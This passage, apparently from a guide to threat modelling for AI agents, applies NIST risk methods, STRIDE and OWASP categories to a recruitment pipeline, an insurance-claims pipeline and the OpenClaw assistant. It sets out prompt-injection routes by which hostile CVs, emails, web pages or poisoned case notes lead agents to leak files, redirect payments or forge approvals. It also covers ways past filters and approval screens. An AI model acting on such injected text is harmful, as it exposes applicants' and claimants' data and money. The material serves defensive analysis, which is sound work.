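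In the second attack, a hostile CV gets the scheduling agent to email out other people's files. Fewer applicants want those, so the team rates the chance of an attempt as moderate. Nothing in the pipeline would stop the email, so the chance that an attempt causes harm is high, and the overall likelihood is moderate. The impact is also moderate, since NIST's description of that level includes significant harm to individuals short of serious injury. The resulting risk is moderate, and this attack deserves attention before the first one even though it is rarer.

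If the firm then configures its mail server to refuse unfamiliar recipients, the chance of harm might drop to low, which would make the overall likelihood and the risk low too. This new risk rating is the residual risk, and the register should show it next to the original rating.

A filter on incoming CVs could stop many attacks without changing the risk rating. Suppose the team uses test results as its score for the chance of harm, and a filter cuts successful attacks from 75 in a hundred to 25. Both scores fall within the moderate band. Even if the score dropped from very high to moderate, the second attack would remain a moderate risk. At the edge of a band, though, a change from 21 to 20 is enough to lower the score's rating. NIST cautions that assessments are often imprecise and that borderline cases can change the order of priorities, and it recommends recording the reasons for each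 rating. For an agent, those reasons should include the test result and the kind of attack the testers used.

Attackers also respond to defences. NIST calls this threat shifting, and says they may wait, choose another target, add resources or change their method. A filter's rating therefore soon goes out of date, particularly if the testers only replayed known attacks. An adaptive attack, which testers design and revise against the particular defence, gives a better estimate of how well the filter works.

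Teams don't have to use NIST's table for overall likelihood. They may take the higher of the two ratings, take the lower, use a weighted average, or ignore one of them, as long as they state the rule. Ignoring the chance of an attempt makes sense for an inbox that anyone can email, where an attempt takes almost no effort. But the choice of rule can change the result, so two teams that agree on every fact could report different risks. If the firm had rated the impact of the file leak as high, for example, the published tables would give a moderate risk, while ignoring the chance of an attempt would give a high one.

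The FAIR Institute, which promotes a rival method, also splits likelihood in two. Its example, in FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, is a denial-of-service attack on a website, for which it estimates how likely attacks are and the probability that one causes downtime. With real numbers the two can simply be multiplied. If 40 hostile CVs arrive in a year and 5% of them succeed, the firm should expect

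$$40 \times 0.05 = 2$$

leaks a year. A manager can compare that with the price of a control, which is hard to do with "moderate". Few firms know either number for prompt injection, though, and a guess with a decimal point is still a guess. The five levels are adequate for a first assessment, and the firm can switch to counts once its logs supply them.

In the second table, the risk level never exceeds the impact level. This can understate the risk from agents, which can repeat a small error very quickly. Wrongly rejecting one applicant has a low impact, so the risk can't rise above low however often it happens. NIST addresses this by defining the event as the whole series and rating the cumulative harm. The firm should therefore rate "a misread requirement leads to 300 rejections" as one event.

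### Starting from the data

An assessment can start from threats, from vulnerabilities, or from assets and the possible harm to them. NIST notes that the starting point can bias the result and cause a team to overlook some risks, so it suggests a second pass from another starting point. NIST's draft SP 800-154, the *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, describes one such pass. NIST released the draft in 2016 and has never finalized it.

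The draft's method starts with a particular set of data and has four steps. The team identifies the system and the data, including every place where the data may be and who may use it there. It then selects the attack vectors to consider, describes the controls that could block them, and analyses the model as a whole to decide which controls are worth their cost. For the recruitment firm, the data might be the candidates' files. These are in the applications folder, but parts of them also appear in the screening agent's prompt, its summaries, the scheduling agent's prompt, outgoing email and the logs, which a team that began with attackers could easily forget.

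For agents, the team has to trace the untrusted content as well as the files that need protection. The draft, written years earlier, had no reason to include this second trace. The most dangerous places are where the two meet. In this pipeline, they meet in the scheduling agent's prompt, which can contain both a stranger's request and another person's file.

### Choosing controls from SP 800-53

SP 800-53 contains roughly a thousand controls and refinements. A federal agency categorises its system by the worst harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause, then takes the matching baseline set of controls (low, moderate or high) and tailors it. Tailoring includes setting values that the controls leave open. For example, the authorisation control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires an organisation to update its authorisations at a frequency it chooses.

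An overlay is a set of tailoring decisions prepared in advance for one kind of system. It specifies which controls to use from the catalogue, modifies them for special risks, adds guidance and sets some of the values they leave open. NIST describes its planned AI overlays as a voluntary starting point. Until it publishes the ones for agents, teams have to interpret the controls themselves. The table gives interpretations of four controls.

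| Control | What it requires | In the recruitment pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6 Least Privilege | Users, and processes acting for them, have only the access their tasks need | The scheduling agent can open only the application for which it is booking an interview |
| AU-3 Content of Audit Records | Records show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | Each email's log entry names the agent, the recruiter it worked for and the CVs in its prompt |
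| AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement | The system enforces rules on where information may travel | Text from one candidate's file can't go into an email to another candidate |
| SC-7 Boundary Protection | The system monitors and controls communications at its outer edge and at key internal interfaces | A mail gateway refuses unfamiliar recipients, and summaries pass between the agents in a fixed format |

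Least privilege applies to agents with little change, since an agent is a process acting for a user, but people don't follow it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post on agents' identities, describes users who share their own logins with agents, and developers who give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them. Giving broad access to an agent is also more dangerous than giving it to an employee, because an agent may quickly try many routes to its goal and use data or tools that nobody expected. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system operating it, with narrow, short-lived credentials.

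Audit depends on that separate identity. If the scheduling agent uses a recruiter's login, the log will show that the recruiter sent the files, and the firm can't prove otherwise. A separate identity doesn't explain why the agent acted, so the firm also needs to know which document was in the prompt. "Source" in the table therefore includes that document, while a conventional log might record only the program that sent the message.

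Information flow is the hardest of the four. A program can enforce a rule about outside text only if it can identify that text, and a language model's summary doesn't show which parts came from outside. Ordinary code could mark everything the screening agent writes after opening a CV as untrusted. This is safe, but nearly all of the agent's output would be marked, and the scheduling agent could do little with it unless the firm allowed exceptions.

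Boundary protection needs an interface where a check can be placed. The pipeline has one between the agents and one at the mail server, but none inside the prompt. Boundary protection can therefore limit what a deceived model does, but can't prevent the deception.

Asking a person to approve each action won't reliably fill the remaining gaps, because an agent that asks too often trains its user to give in. NIST compares this with attacks on login systems in which the attacker sends approval requests to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. The firm should therefore require approval only for actions that it can't undo.

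### Five responses and one signature

Controls are only one way to deal with a risk. NIST's glossary entry *risk response*, which draws on SP 800-39, lists accepting, avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring. The recruitment firm could accept the occasional undeserved interview. It could avoid the file leak by removing the scheduling agent's mailbox and having recruiters send the invitations, or mitigate it with the mail gateway. Sharing moves part of the responsibility to another organisation, for instance through a contract that makes a supplier responsible for the gateway, while transferring moves all of the liability, usually to an insurer.

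NIST counts harm to individuals as well as harm to the organisation, and neither a contract nor an insurance policy does much for the candidates whose files have leaked. A firm that only buys insurance protects its own finances without reducing the risk to candidates.

According to InterPARES Trust, an archives research project whose glossary quotes SP 800-39, mitigation suits the part of a risk "that cannot be accepted, avoided, shared, or transferred". Teams that build agents tend to start with mitigation, by looking for a filter. Avoidance deserves more attention here than in most systems, because hidden instructions cannot make an agent use a permission it lacks.

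After the team has chosen its responses, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), an authorising official makes this decision in the sixth of seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. At CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, this official is the chief information officer. The official receives a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' findings and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses, then grants or refuses permission to operate. The official can't delegate this decision, though staff can do the preparation.

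The guidance reproduced by CSF Tools describes authorising officials as senior people who oversee the budget or are responsible for the work the system supports. By signing, they explicitly accept the risk. Risk acceptance here means a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to operate with a stated residual risk. In the recruitment firm, that person might be the managing director. It shouldn't be the engineer who built the pipeline, because he would be judging his own work and doesn't answer for the candidates' data.

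An agent's authorisation can become outdated even if nobody in the firm changes the agent. A supplier may replace the language model, so that the test results behind the ratings no longer describe the model in use. NIST says that any assessment is valid only for a limited time and asks organisations to monitor the factors behind it. For agents, the signed decision should name the model version, tools and permissions it covers, so that the official reviews the authorisation again if any of them changes.

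### NIST's work on agents

NIST has published a good deal about agents since 2025, but under two names. An executive order of 29 September 2026, on "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". An "SI agent" in a NIST document is the same thing as an AI agent, and need not surpass human beings. NIST has left its earlier publications unchanged, so a reader has to search for both terms.

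The main documents do different jobs:

- AI 100-2e2025, from March 2025, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. It treats indirect prompt injection separately from attacks that a user types in directly. A team can use its terms to describe threats, but it still needs SP 800-30 to rate them.
- IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile, is a draft. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three matters: securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It works at the level of desired outcomes, which is more general than the controls in SP 800-53.
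- AI 800-5 summarises what people told the government about the security of agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that worries about security hold back adoption.
- Guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to other software, became final on 15 September 2026 (NIST (2026) announced them). They aren't specific to agents, but they address the stolen and long-lived credentials described above.
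- Ten design tenets for agents' identities followed on 27 October, when Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set them out with three co-authors.

The tenets are the most directly useful of these for a pipeline. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: each agent has an identity distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it, its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people step in when an action carries higher stakes. The system keeps the agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and records its actions in a log the agent can't alter. NIST adds that stopping a confused deputy requires combining several of these measures, including having deterministic code make access decisions. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't satisfy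 every tenet.

The tenets belong to a project that began with a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew more than 600 responses. The project excludes systems that consist only of a language model, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. It also isn't aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, so a job board's agent that writes to the recruitment firm would fall outside it. The concept paper leaves the risk assessment to whoever adopts its recommendations, so the firm would still have to carry out the SP 800-30 assessment itself.

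NIST's control overlays would help most with choosing safeguards, but they are late. NIST published a concept paper for them in August 2025 and hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year starting that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. The project's abbreviation changed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026. By early December 2026, NIST had published neither of the overlays for agents.

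### Whether the old principles are enough

Most respondents to the government's questions thought that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adaptation. Hardly anyone could disagree with so general a statement, and the agreement may partly reflect who replied. For example, the OpenID Foundation (2026) develops identity standards, and its members include practitioners from technology companies and security vendors, so one would expect it to favour building on such standards. Even so, it describes in its filing a gap between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what anyone has put into practice.

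NIST's guidance on risk assessment applies well to agents. Every task in SP 800-30 works for the recruitment pipeline. The main difficulty is a lack of data on attempted and successful attacks, which is not a fault in the procedure. NIST's guidance on least privilege and audit also applies, and it shows that most current failures are of kinds that have been known for decades. A firm could remove a good part of its risk, without any new theory, by giving each agent its own narrow, short-lived credentials.

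It is weaker for decisions that depend on where a request came from. In comments on NIST's post, one reader objected that permissions control an agent's reach but not what it does within that reach. Another pointed out that an agent can drift from its assigned task even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Both describe the confused deputy problem. Narrow permissions reduce the damage, but the scheduling agent must be able to send some email to be useful, and a hostile CV can contain a request for an email the agent is allowed to send. To refuse, the system would have to track where the request came from. Information flow control has had that aim for decades, but there is no dependable way to apply it to a model's output without blocking most of the agent's work. The overlays will be of limited help to multi-agent pipelines unless they address this.

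## Listing the threats to an insurance-claims pipeline

In this constructed example, a motor insurer receives claims by email. An intake agent reads the claimants' emails and attachments, and a research agent opens repair shops' web pages to check whether a shop exists and what it charges. Both write summaries to shared case notes. An assessor agent reads the notes and recommends a decision. A payment agent pays up to €1,000 on its own and emails claimants and shops. A human handler approves larger sums.

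Insurers already run systems much like this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Nemo, a set of seven agents that handles Australian claims under AUD 500 for food that spoils in power cuts. One agent summarises all the agents' decisions for a person, who decides whether to pay. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. The constructed pipeline pays small claims automatically, while for large ones an agent writes a summary and a person decides whether to pay.

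The example pipeline has the weaknesses of a hurried first version. All four agents use one login. The case notes remain after a claim closes, and the assessor agent searches them for similar claims. The €1,000 limit exists only in the payment agent's instructions, so the agent itself judges whether a handler has approved a larger sum. The insurer wants to protect its money, the claimants' files, the correctness of its decisions, its capacity to process claims on time and within budget, and the records that prove what happened.

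### Tracing outside text

Before looking for threats, the team needs to know how far text from outsiders can get through the pipeline. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) calls the two ends of that path the source and the sink. A source is a tool whose result may contain text that an attacker controls, such as an email reader. A sink is a tool that can do damage when the agent calls it, such as one that sends email or makes a payment.

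Between the two, text can travel in ways that a search for matching words would miss. An agent may paraphrase the text in a summary, or store it and retrieve it in a later session. The text may also change the agent's decision without being copied, as when an email marked urgent makes the agent choose a different tool.

On paper, the team can trace all of this with one crude rule. It marks what outsiders write, then marks everything that receives anything from a marked element, and repeats until a round adds nothing new:

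$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{\, v : u \to v \text{ for some } u \in M_k \,\}$$

Here $M_0$ contains the emails, attachments and web pages, and $u \to v$ means that $v$ receives something from $u$. The first round marks the intake and research agents. The second adds the case notes, the logs and the research agent's outgoing web requests, and the third adds the assessor agent. The fourth adds the payment agent and the handler's screen, and the fifth adds bank transfers, outgoing email and the handler's approval. The team can repeat the trace from other starting points, such as a supplier's software package.

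The rule applies no matter which program wrote a summary. Even when the insurer's own intake agent writes it, every statement in it may have come from a claimant.

| Flow | What crosses | Trust boundary | Asset at stake | Outside text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant → intake agent | Emails, photographs, invoices | Outside to inside | Correct decisions, capacity | Direct |
| Repair shop's site → research agent | Prices, descriptions, reviews | Outside to inside | Correct decisions | Direct |
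| Research agent → repair shop's site | The addresses it requests | Inside to outside | Claimants' files | Rewritten |
| Intake and research agents → case notes | Summaries | Reading agents to shared store | Correct decisions | Rewritten |
| Case notes → research and assessor agents | Notes on this claim and, for the assessor, similar ones | Shared store to agents | Correct decisions | Rewritten, including text from other claims |
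| Policy database → assessor agent | Cover, registered bank account | Company records to agent | Money, claimants' files | In fields that customers filled in |
| Assessor agent → payment agent | Decision, amount, payee, reasons | Deciding agent to acting agent | Money | Rewritten |
| Assessor agent → handler | Summary and recommendation | Software to person | Money | Rewritten |
| Handler → payment agent | Claim number, amount, yes or no | Person to acting agent | Money | Influence only |
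| Payment agent → bank | Account, amount, reference | Inside to outside | Money | Rewritten |
| Payment agent → claimants and shops | Email | Inside to outside | Claimants' files | Rewritten |
| Suppliers → all agents | Models, packages, tool descriptions | Outside to inside | Everything the login reaches | Direct |
| All components → logs | Requests, results, errors | Agents to log store | Records | Copied and rewritten |
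| Password store → all agents | The shared login | Secrets to agents | Money, claimants' files | None |

Only one flow in the table is entirely unmarked. The rule would therefore be useless as an alarm in a running system, because it would go off for every honest claim. Cai and colleagues built a more selective tool, NeuroTaint, which analyses an agent's log afterwards. It compares meanings to find paraphrases, and tests whether the agent would still have made the same call if the suspect text had been neutral. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real flows from source to sink, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. The crude rule is still good enough for listing threats, because a false alarm then only adds one question.

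The marks don't all mean the same thing. The handler's approval is a yes or no, so a claimant's words can influence it but can't appear in it. The registered bank account came from an outsider, but one who was entitled to supply it. The team should therefore write the possible author beside each mark, because a policyholder is entitled to say where their own money goes and someone who posts a review on a repair shop's website is not.

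Other ways of drawing boundaries would hide some of these routes. The template in MAESTRO's *Quickstart* puts databases in a high-trust zone, which would include the case notes even though strangers supplied much of their content. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system, draws eight boundaries and assumes that flows inside each one are secure because the components trust each other. If the claims team drew one boundary around its four agents and made the same assumption, it would not examine the messages between them. Microsoft reports in its advice on threat modelling for AI that many teams find failures more likely in the gaps between components than at the most obvious boundaries.

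### The twelve threats

With the flows marked, the team asks the six STRIDE questions about each boundary. It then goes through OWASP's ten agentic categories for threats it did not find with STRIDE, and asks two questions of its own: what happens if an agent is wrong, and what happens if the outside text is false. After merging duplicates, the team has twelve threats. The table gives the closest category for each, or a dash where none fits well.

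| Threat | Source | Path | Asset | STRIDE | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Redirected payment | A fraudster posing as the repair shop | Email → case notes → assessor agent → payment agent | Money | Elevation of privilege | ASI01 |
| C2 Other claimants' data sent by email | Anyone who writes to the claims address | Email → case notes → assessor agent → payment agent's outgoing mail | Claimants' files | Information disclosure | ASI02 |
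| C3 Data leaked through web requests | A site's owner, or someone who posts on the site | Web page → research agent → next address requested | Claimants' files | Information disclosure | ASI02 |
| C4 Poisoned case notes | A claimant | Email → case notes → assessor agent, on a later claim | Correct decisions | Tampering | ASI06 |
| C5 Forged approval | A claimant, or an intruder on the network | False record of approval → payment agent | Money, above €1,000 | Spoofing | ASI07 |
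| C6 Over-broad shared credential | Anyone who deceives an agent or finds the login | Any agent, or the stolen login → all systems | Money, claimants' files | Elevation of privilege | ASI03 |
| C7 Compromised tool or package | A supplier, or an intruder at the supplier | Software update → the agent that loads it | Everything the login reaches | Tampering | ASI04 |
| C8 Misled handler | A claimant | Invoice → case notes → summary → handler | Money, above €1,000 | – | ASI09 |
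| C9 Exhausted budget | A claimant, or many at once | Huge attachments → intake agent | Capacity | Denial of service | – |
| C10 Missing logs | The insurer's own set-up, or an intruder | An action with no entry, or a deleted entry | Records | Repudiation | – |
| C11 Wrong payment with no attacker | An agent's mistake or an outdated rule | Assessor agent → payment agent | Money, correct decisions | – | ASI08 |
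| C12 False facts without instructions | A claimant or a repair shop | Invoice and web page → case notes → assessor agent → payment agent | Money | – | – |

### Where outsiders' text comes in

A dishonest claimant can deceive the agents without giving them any instructions. In C12, the claimant sends an invoice for a repair that never took place. The research agent opens the web address on the invoice and finds a shop with matching prices, because the same person made both the invoice and the website. The case notes now contain two sources that agree. A filter for hidden instructions will find nothing, and every agent has done its proper task. This kind of fraud is old, but the pipeline adds a check that only appears to be independent.

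C9 arises because the insurer pays for every token the intake agent reads, while an attachment of several thousand pages costs almost nothing to send. A short message may have the same effect. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the longer taxonomy behind the ten categories, describes an attack that traps an agent in ever deeper rounds of self-analysis until it can no longer do its work. C9 can also occur without malice, since thousands of honest claimants sending large photographs after a storm could use up the same budget.

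C3 crosses the boundary in the other direction. Each time the research agent opens a web page, it sends the page's address to the site's server. If a page persuades the agent to include claim details in the next address it requests, the site's owner can read them in the server's records. The research agent has no mailbox, so a team that associates leaks with email would probably miss this threat. In a related example from Cai and colleagues, a poisoned search result changes which tool an agent calls, and the agent sends its findings to a stranger's server. The text that caused the change need not appear in what the agent sends.

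### Case notes that outlast a claim

In C4, a claimant with a small, genuine claim gets a false rule into the notes, such as that the insurer no longer applies a deductible to a certain kind of damage. Weeks later, the assessor agent retrieves the note as a precedent and applies the rule to somebody else's claim. OWASP describes a similar attack on a customer service system, where false refund policies in shared memory lead other agents to make wrong decisions, causing financial losses and disputes.

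The delay makes C4 hard to investigate. The later claim contains nothing suspicious, and the agent that reads the note retrieves it from the insurer's own store. In one test by Cai and colleagues, an agent saved a document on the first day and used it in a report on the fourth. A rival tracking tool, FIDES, had access only to the later session and so could not connect the report to its source. In any C4 investigation, the claims team should therefore record both the date the note arrived and the date an agent first relied on it.

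### From recommendation to payment

The payment agent can send both money and email, so most of the serious attack paths end there. C1 begins with an email that seems to come from the repair shop and asks for payment to a different account. The intake agent summarises the request, the assessor agent includes the new account in its recommendation, and the payment agent pays. The €1,000 limit applies to each payment, not the total, so a fraudster who succeeds once can try the same attack on other claims.

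C2 follows nearly the same path but ends with an outgoing email that contains other people's files. The leak may be gradual. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, points out that a hostile agent can collect over many messages what no single message reveals. A person could do the same by writing to the claims address several times about "similar cases", and each reply might look harmless to someone checking it on its own.

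C5 concerns sums above the limit. The payment agent is supposed to wait for a handler's approval, but it reads that approval as text, next to other text that a claimant may have influenced. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this kind, in which outside text passes for trusted data such as a sender's name or a tool's response. The agent continues with its own task but acts on false information about who said what. Defences that kept the success rate of ordinary injected instructions below 1% let through up to 50% of these attacks. Choi and colleagues conclude that separating instructions from data is not enough, because an agent must also separate trusted data from untrusted data.

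C1, C5 and C12 therefore depend on different errors. In C1 the agents treat an outsider's request as an order from the insurer. In C5 they mistake an outsider's text for the insurer's record. In C12 they correctly identify the claimant as the source of the facts but accept those facts as true.

An intruder on the insurer's network could also send the payment agent a false approval directly. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) examines a system for passing tasks between agents and rates both agent impersonation and the injection of false messages as high risks. It recommends digital signatures, among other measures. A signature would expose the intruder but wouldn't help against the claimant, because the assessor agent would validly sign a message containing the claimant's imitation of an approval.

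### What the handler sees

The handler is supposed to catch the expensive mistakes but sees only the assessor agent's account of the claim. In C8, a claimant's wording passes through two summaries and reaches the handler as the insurer's own finding. A phrase such as "damage consistent with the accident" may have started as the claimant's opinion. Nemo's human reviewers also receive an agent's summary, though the sums are much smaller.

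The approval screen can also hide part of what the handler is approving. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of a button labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" that triggers five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. The problem gets worse with several agents, because the screen may show one agent's three steps and another's four, but never the eleven that result when the first agent triggers the second. In the claims pipeline, "approve €4,200" might also approve a new bank account and an email with attachments. The paper also mentions approval requests that go through by default when nobody answers in time. An attacker can exploit this by submitting a request late on a Friday. The claims team should find out what its queue does with unanswered requests before it counts the handler as a safeguard.

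### Logins, packages, logs and mistakes

The remaining threats don't start with a particular message, so a team following the flow of claims could miss them. C6 arises because all four agents share one login. The research agent needs only to read web pages and write notes, but its login can also order payments. A web page that deceives the agent could in principle get it to order a payment from the bank without going through the assessor agent.

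The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that agents at insurance companies make claim decisions while logged in as human adjusters. It also says contributors have seen tokens valid for four months stored for agents to use. A thief who found the claims pipeline's login wouldn't need to deceive any agent.

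C7 also needs no claimant. The intake agent uses an outside package to extract text from attachments, and whoever controls that package can alter every invoice before the agent reads it. Inspecting the package at installation may not reveal this. The OpenID Foundation describes demonstrations in which a harmless-looking tool, such as one that supplies a random fact each day, later changed its behaviour and interfered with other tools that the agent trusted.

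Missing logs (C10) harm the insurer when it has to explain another problem. If a claimant denies having supplied a new bank account, the insurer needs linked records of the original email, the summary, the recommendation and the payment order. According to the OpenID Foundation, the last service in a chain of agents may see only the agent that made the final request, not the person who started the chain. An intruder may also delete selected log entries. In an expense-reimbursement system in MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, somebody does this so that the log still looks complete.

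The same expense system illustrates C11. An agent approves a receipt once and flags the identical receipt the next time. It applies last year's policy because nobody updated the index it searches, or it skips validation between gathering data and approval. In the worst case, the model invents a rule, a search finds a passage that seems to support it, and the agent pays. These scenarios are plausible, not recorded incidents, but none of them needs an attacker or an unusual fault.

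The register should state that C11 has no attacker, because this can affect who bears the loss. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, whereas an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. The claims insurer's own cyber policy might therefore cover C1 but not C11, even if the two payments look identical at the bank.

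### What each checklist finds and misses

Nine of the twelve threats fit reasonably well into STRIDE's categories. STRIDE misses C8, C11 and C12, in which nobody exceeds their rights. The handler is allowed to approve the claim, the payment agent to pay it, and the claimant to submit an invoice.

OWASP's ten categories also cover nine of the threats, but not the same nine. They include the misled handler and the mistake that spreads, but have no separate category for exhausted budgets or missing logs. OWASP's longer taxonomy lists both, as T4 Resource Overload and T8 Repudiation and Untraceability, so it is the better choice for a pipeline that handles money if a team has time for only one OWASP document. The longer taxonomy deliberately leaves out threats that aren't specific to agents, so a team would need OWASP's other guides for the takeover of a repair shop's mailbox, which is a likely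 start for C1.

C12 is the only threat that both lists miss. The nearest agentic category is ASI06, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as poisoned memory or retrieved material that influences an agent's future behaviour, whereas a false invoice affects the claim it belongs to. The longer taxonomy comes closer, since its entry on memory poisoning includes false data in short-term memory. The team found C12 because, when tracing outside text, it asked for each mark what would happen if the text were false, as well as if it contained instructions.

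These counts come from one invented pipeline, and they would change if the team divided the threats differently. In a much larger comparison, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic guidance came first, with 65.3% coverage. If that percentage is the average score divided by three, the average was 1.96, just under the 2 that they treated as the minimum to expect. The frameworks scored lowest on unpredictable behaviour (1.231 on average) and data leakage (1.340), the areas that C11, C2 and C3 fall into.

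The study probably makes the lists look worse than they are. A language model proposed the threats, one certified specialist did the initial review, and the method excluded anything earlier guidance had documented for single models. Frameworks therefore got no credit for handling familiar problems well, and those problems make up a good part of the claims team's list. Even so, the low score for unpredictable behaviour is consistent with the example, where STRIDE has no category for C11 and ASI08 fits it only because the assessor agent's error passes to the payment agent.

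The same OWASP code can mean different threats in different documents, as well as in different editions. In the worked cases from OWASP's multi-agent guide, T16 means inconsistent decisions by a model and T17 means outdated rules. In the December 2025 edition of the longer taxonomy, T16 means abuse of protocols between agents and T17 means a compromised supply chain. A register that contains only "T17" could therefore refer to C7 or C11.

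### Merging duplicates and deciding when to stop

Before merging, C1 was on the list five times: as spoofing at the mailbox, as tampering in the case notes, as elevation of privilege at the payment agent, and under both ASI01 and ASI02. Merging is a large part of the work in real systems too. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) reports that an automated scan of an agent with five tools found 169 data flows but only 9 distinct threats.

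A workable rule is to merge two candidate threats if they damage the same asset and a check in one place could stop both. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* uses similar reasoning to split tampering into two categories. In the first, hostile text passes through the component that builds the prompt, and in the second, hostile data passes through the components that dispatch tool calls and load new skills. Fixing the components involved in one category would leave those in the other exposed.

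By this rule, C2 and C3 stay separate because a check on outgoing email would not catch a web request. The two versions of C5 belong together because the payment agent could reject both the claimant's imitation and the intruder's message by looking up the approval in the handler's own records. An email that only says the shop has changed banks contains no instruction and could go under C12, but it belongs in C1 because a check of the bank account would stop it.

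Unlike the other threats, which are events, C6 is mainly a condition that makes them more harmful. It deserves its own row because a thief can use the login directly. A strict team might instead record it as a vulnerability in each of the other rows, but a weakness listed in eleven places tends to have no owner.

Merging can also go too far. Leath and Huang's scanner reported four medium-severity findings, each a place where data passed from one component to another without a check. Each looked minor, but together they showed that nothing checked data between the user and the database. The merged entry should therefore keep the whole path, including every boundary where a check was missing.

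A team shouldn't keep listing threats until it runs out of ideas, because it may never run out. The number of threats is also a poor guide to when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues' language model produced about 1,700 candidate threats in its first pass, while MAESTRO's *Quickstart* promises 10 to 15 in half an hour and calls the result a starting point.

The flow table gives a better test for when to stop. The team can stop when every sink has at least one path leading to it, every asset appears in at least one row, and a fresh pass from another starting point produces only candidate threats that merge with existing rows. In the example, starting from what claimants could lose turns up the refusal of a valid claim. This refusal goes under C11 because the same misread rule can cause a refusal or an overpayment, and the same check would catch both. Allianz sends possible rejections of food-spoilage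 claims to experienced handlers, a step that the example pipeline lacks for small claims.

The list applies only to the pipeline as drawn. Leath and Huang found that models of agent systems go out of date when developers add a tool, edit a prompt or connect a new memory store, often without thinking of it as a security change. Their scanner can compare the threats before and after each code change and show only the new ones. A team can do the same by hand with the flow table. For example, if the insurer lets the research agent fill in booking forms on repair shops' websites, the team has to add one outgoing flow, repeat the trace from that agent onwards, and recheck C3 and C6.

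## Scoring the risks of a personal assistant, OpenClaw

The twelve threats to the claims pipeline have no ratings yet, so the insurer can't use the list to decide what to fix first. In May 2026, Van hamme and colleagues published MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment), a method that includes a rating step, and demonstrated it on a personal assistant called OpenClaw. MATRA adapts NIST's SP 800-30, but it always starts from harm to the business and works back to the attacks or mistakes that could cause it.

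### The assistant and its owner

OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model act on a person's own computer and accounts. It came out in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot and gathered more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of going viral. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, which receives messages from chat services, passes them to the model and routes the model's commands to the machine.

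Van hamme and colleagues imagine a solo developer who sells an online booking service to other businesses. The developer runs OpenClaw on their own workstation and sends it instructions through the chat app Telegram, such as "check the latest sign-ups". A community plugin lets OpenClaw read and answer customers' support emails. The assistant can also run shell commands, browse the web, edit files and keep long-term memories. Its workspace contains the service's source code and a file with the password to the live database, which the booking site, payment software and sales reports share. The sandbox, which would confine the assistant's commands to an isolated container, is off by default.

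Microsoft's researchers advise against this arrangement, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation"*. They recommend running OpenClaw on a separate device or virtual machine, with narrow credentials and none of the owner's main work accounts. The scenario is still realistic because people often install such tools on the computer they already use.

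### From the system to the possible harms

In system analysis, the first of MATRA's four stages, the analyst draws a data flow diagram and uses it to list the assets. The developer has seven: credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, memory, the assistant itself, the database and the service's customers. Customers count as an asset because the assistant writes to them in the developer's name, and an attacker who controls the assistant could use their trust to steal their passwords.

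The second stage is impact assessment. The analyst keeps only threat sources that have a motive and a way in. Here those are a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an outsider who plants text on web pages, and accidents. The analyst then asks the owner how much the business would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Low" means a quick recovery, "moderate" means noticeable losses and some effort, and "high" means major disruption from which the business might not recover.

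| Asset | Harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Someone steals the keys to outside services | High |
| Messaging accounts | The assistant sends messages nobody authorised | High |
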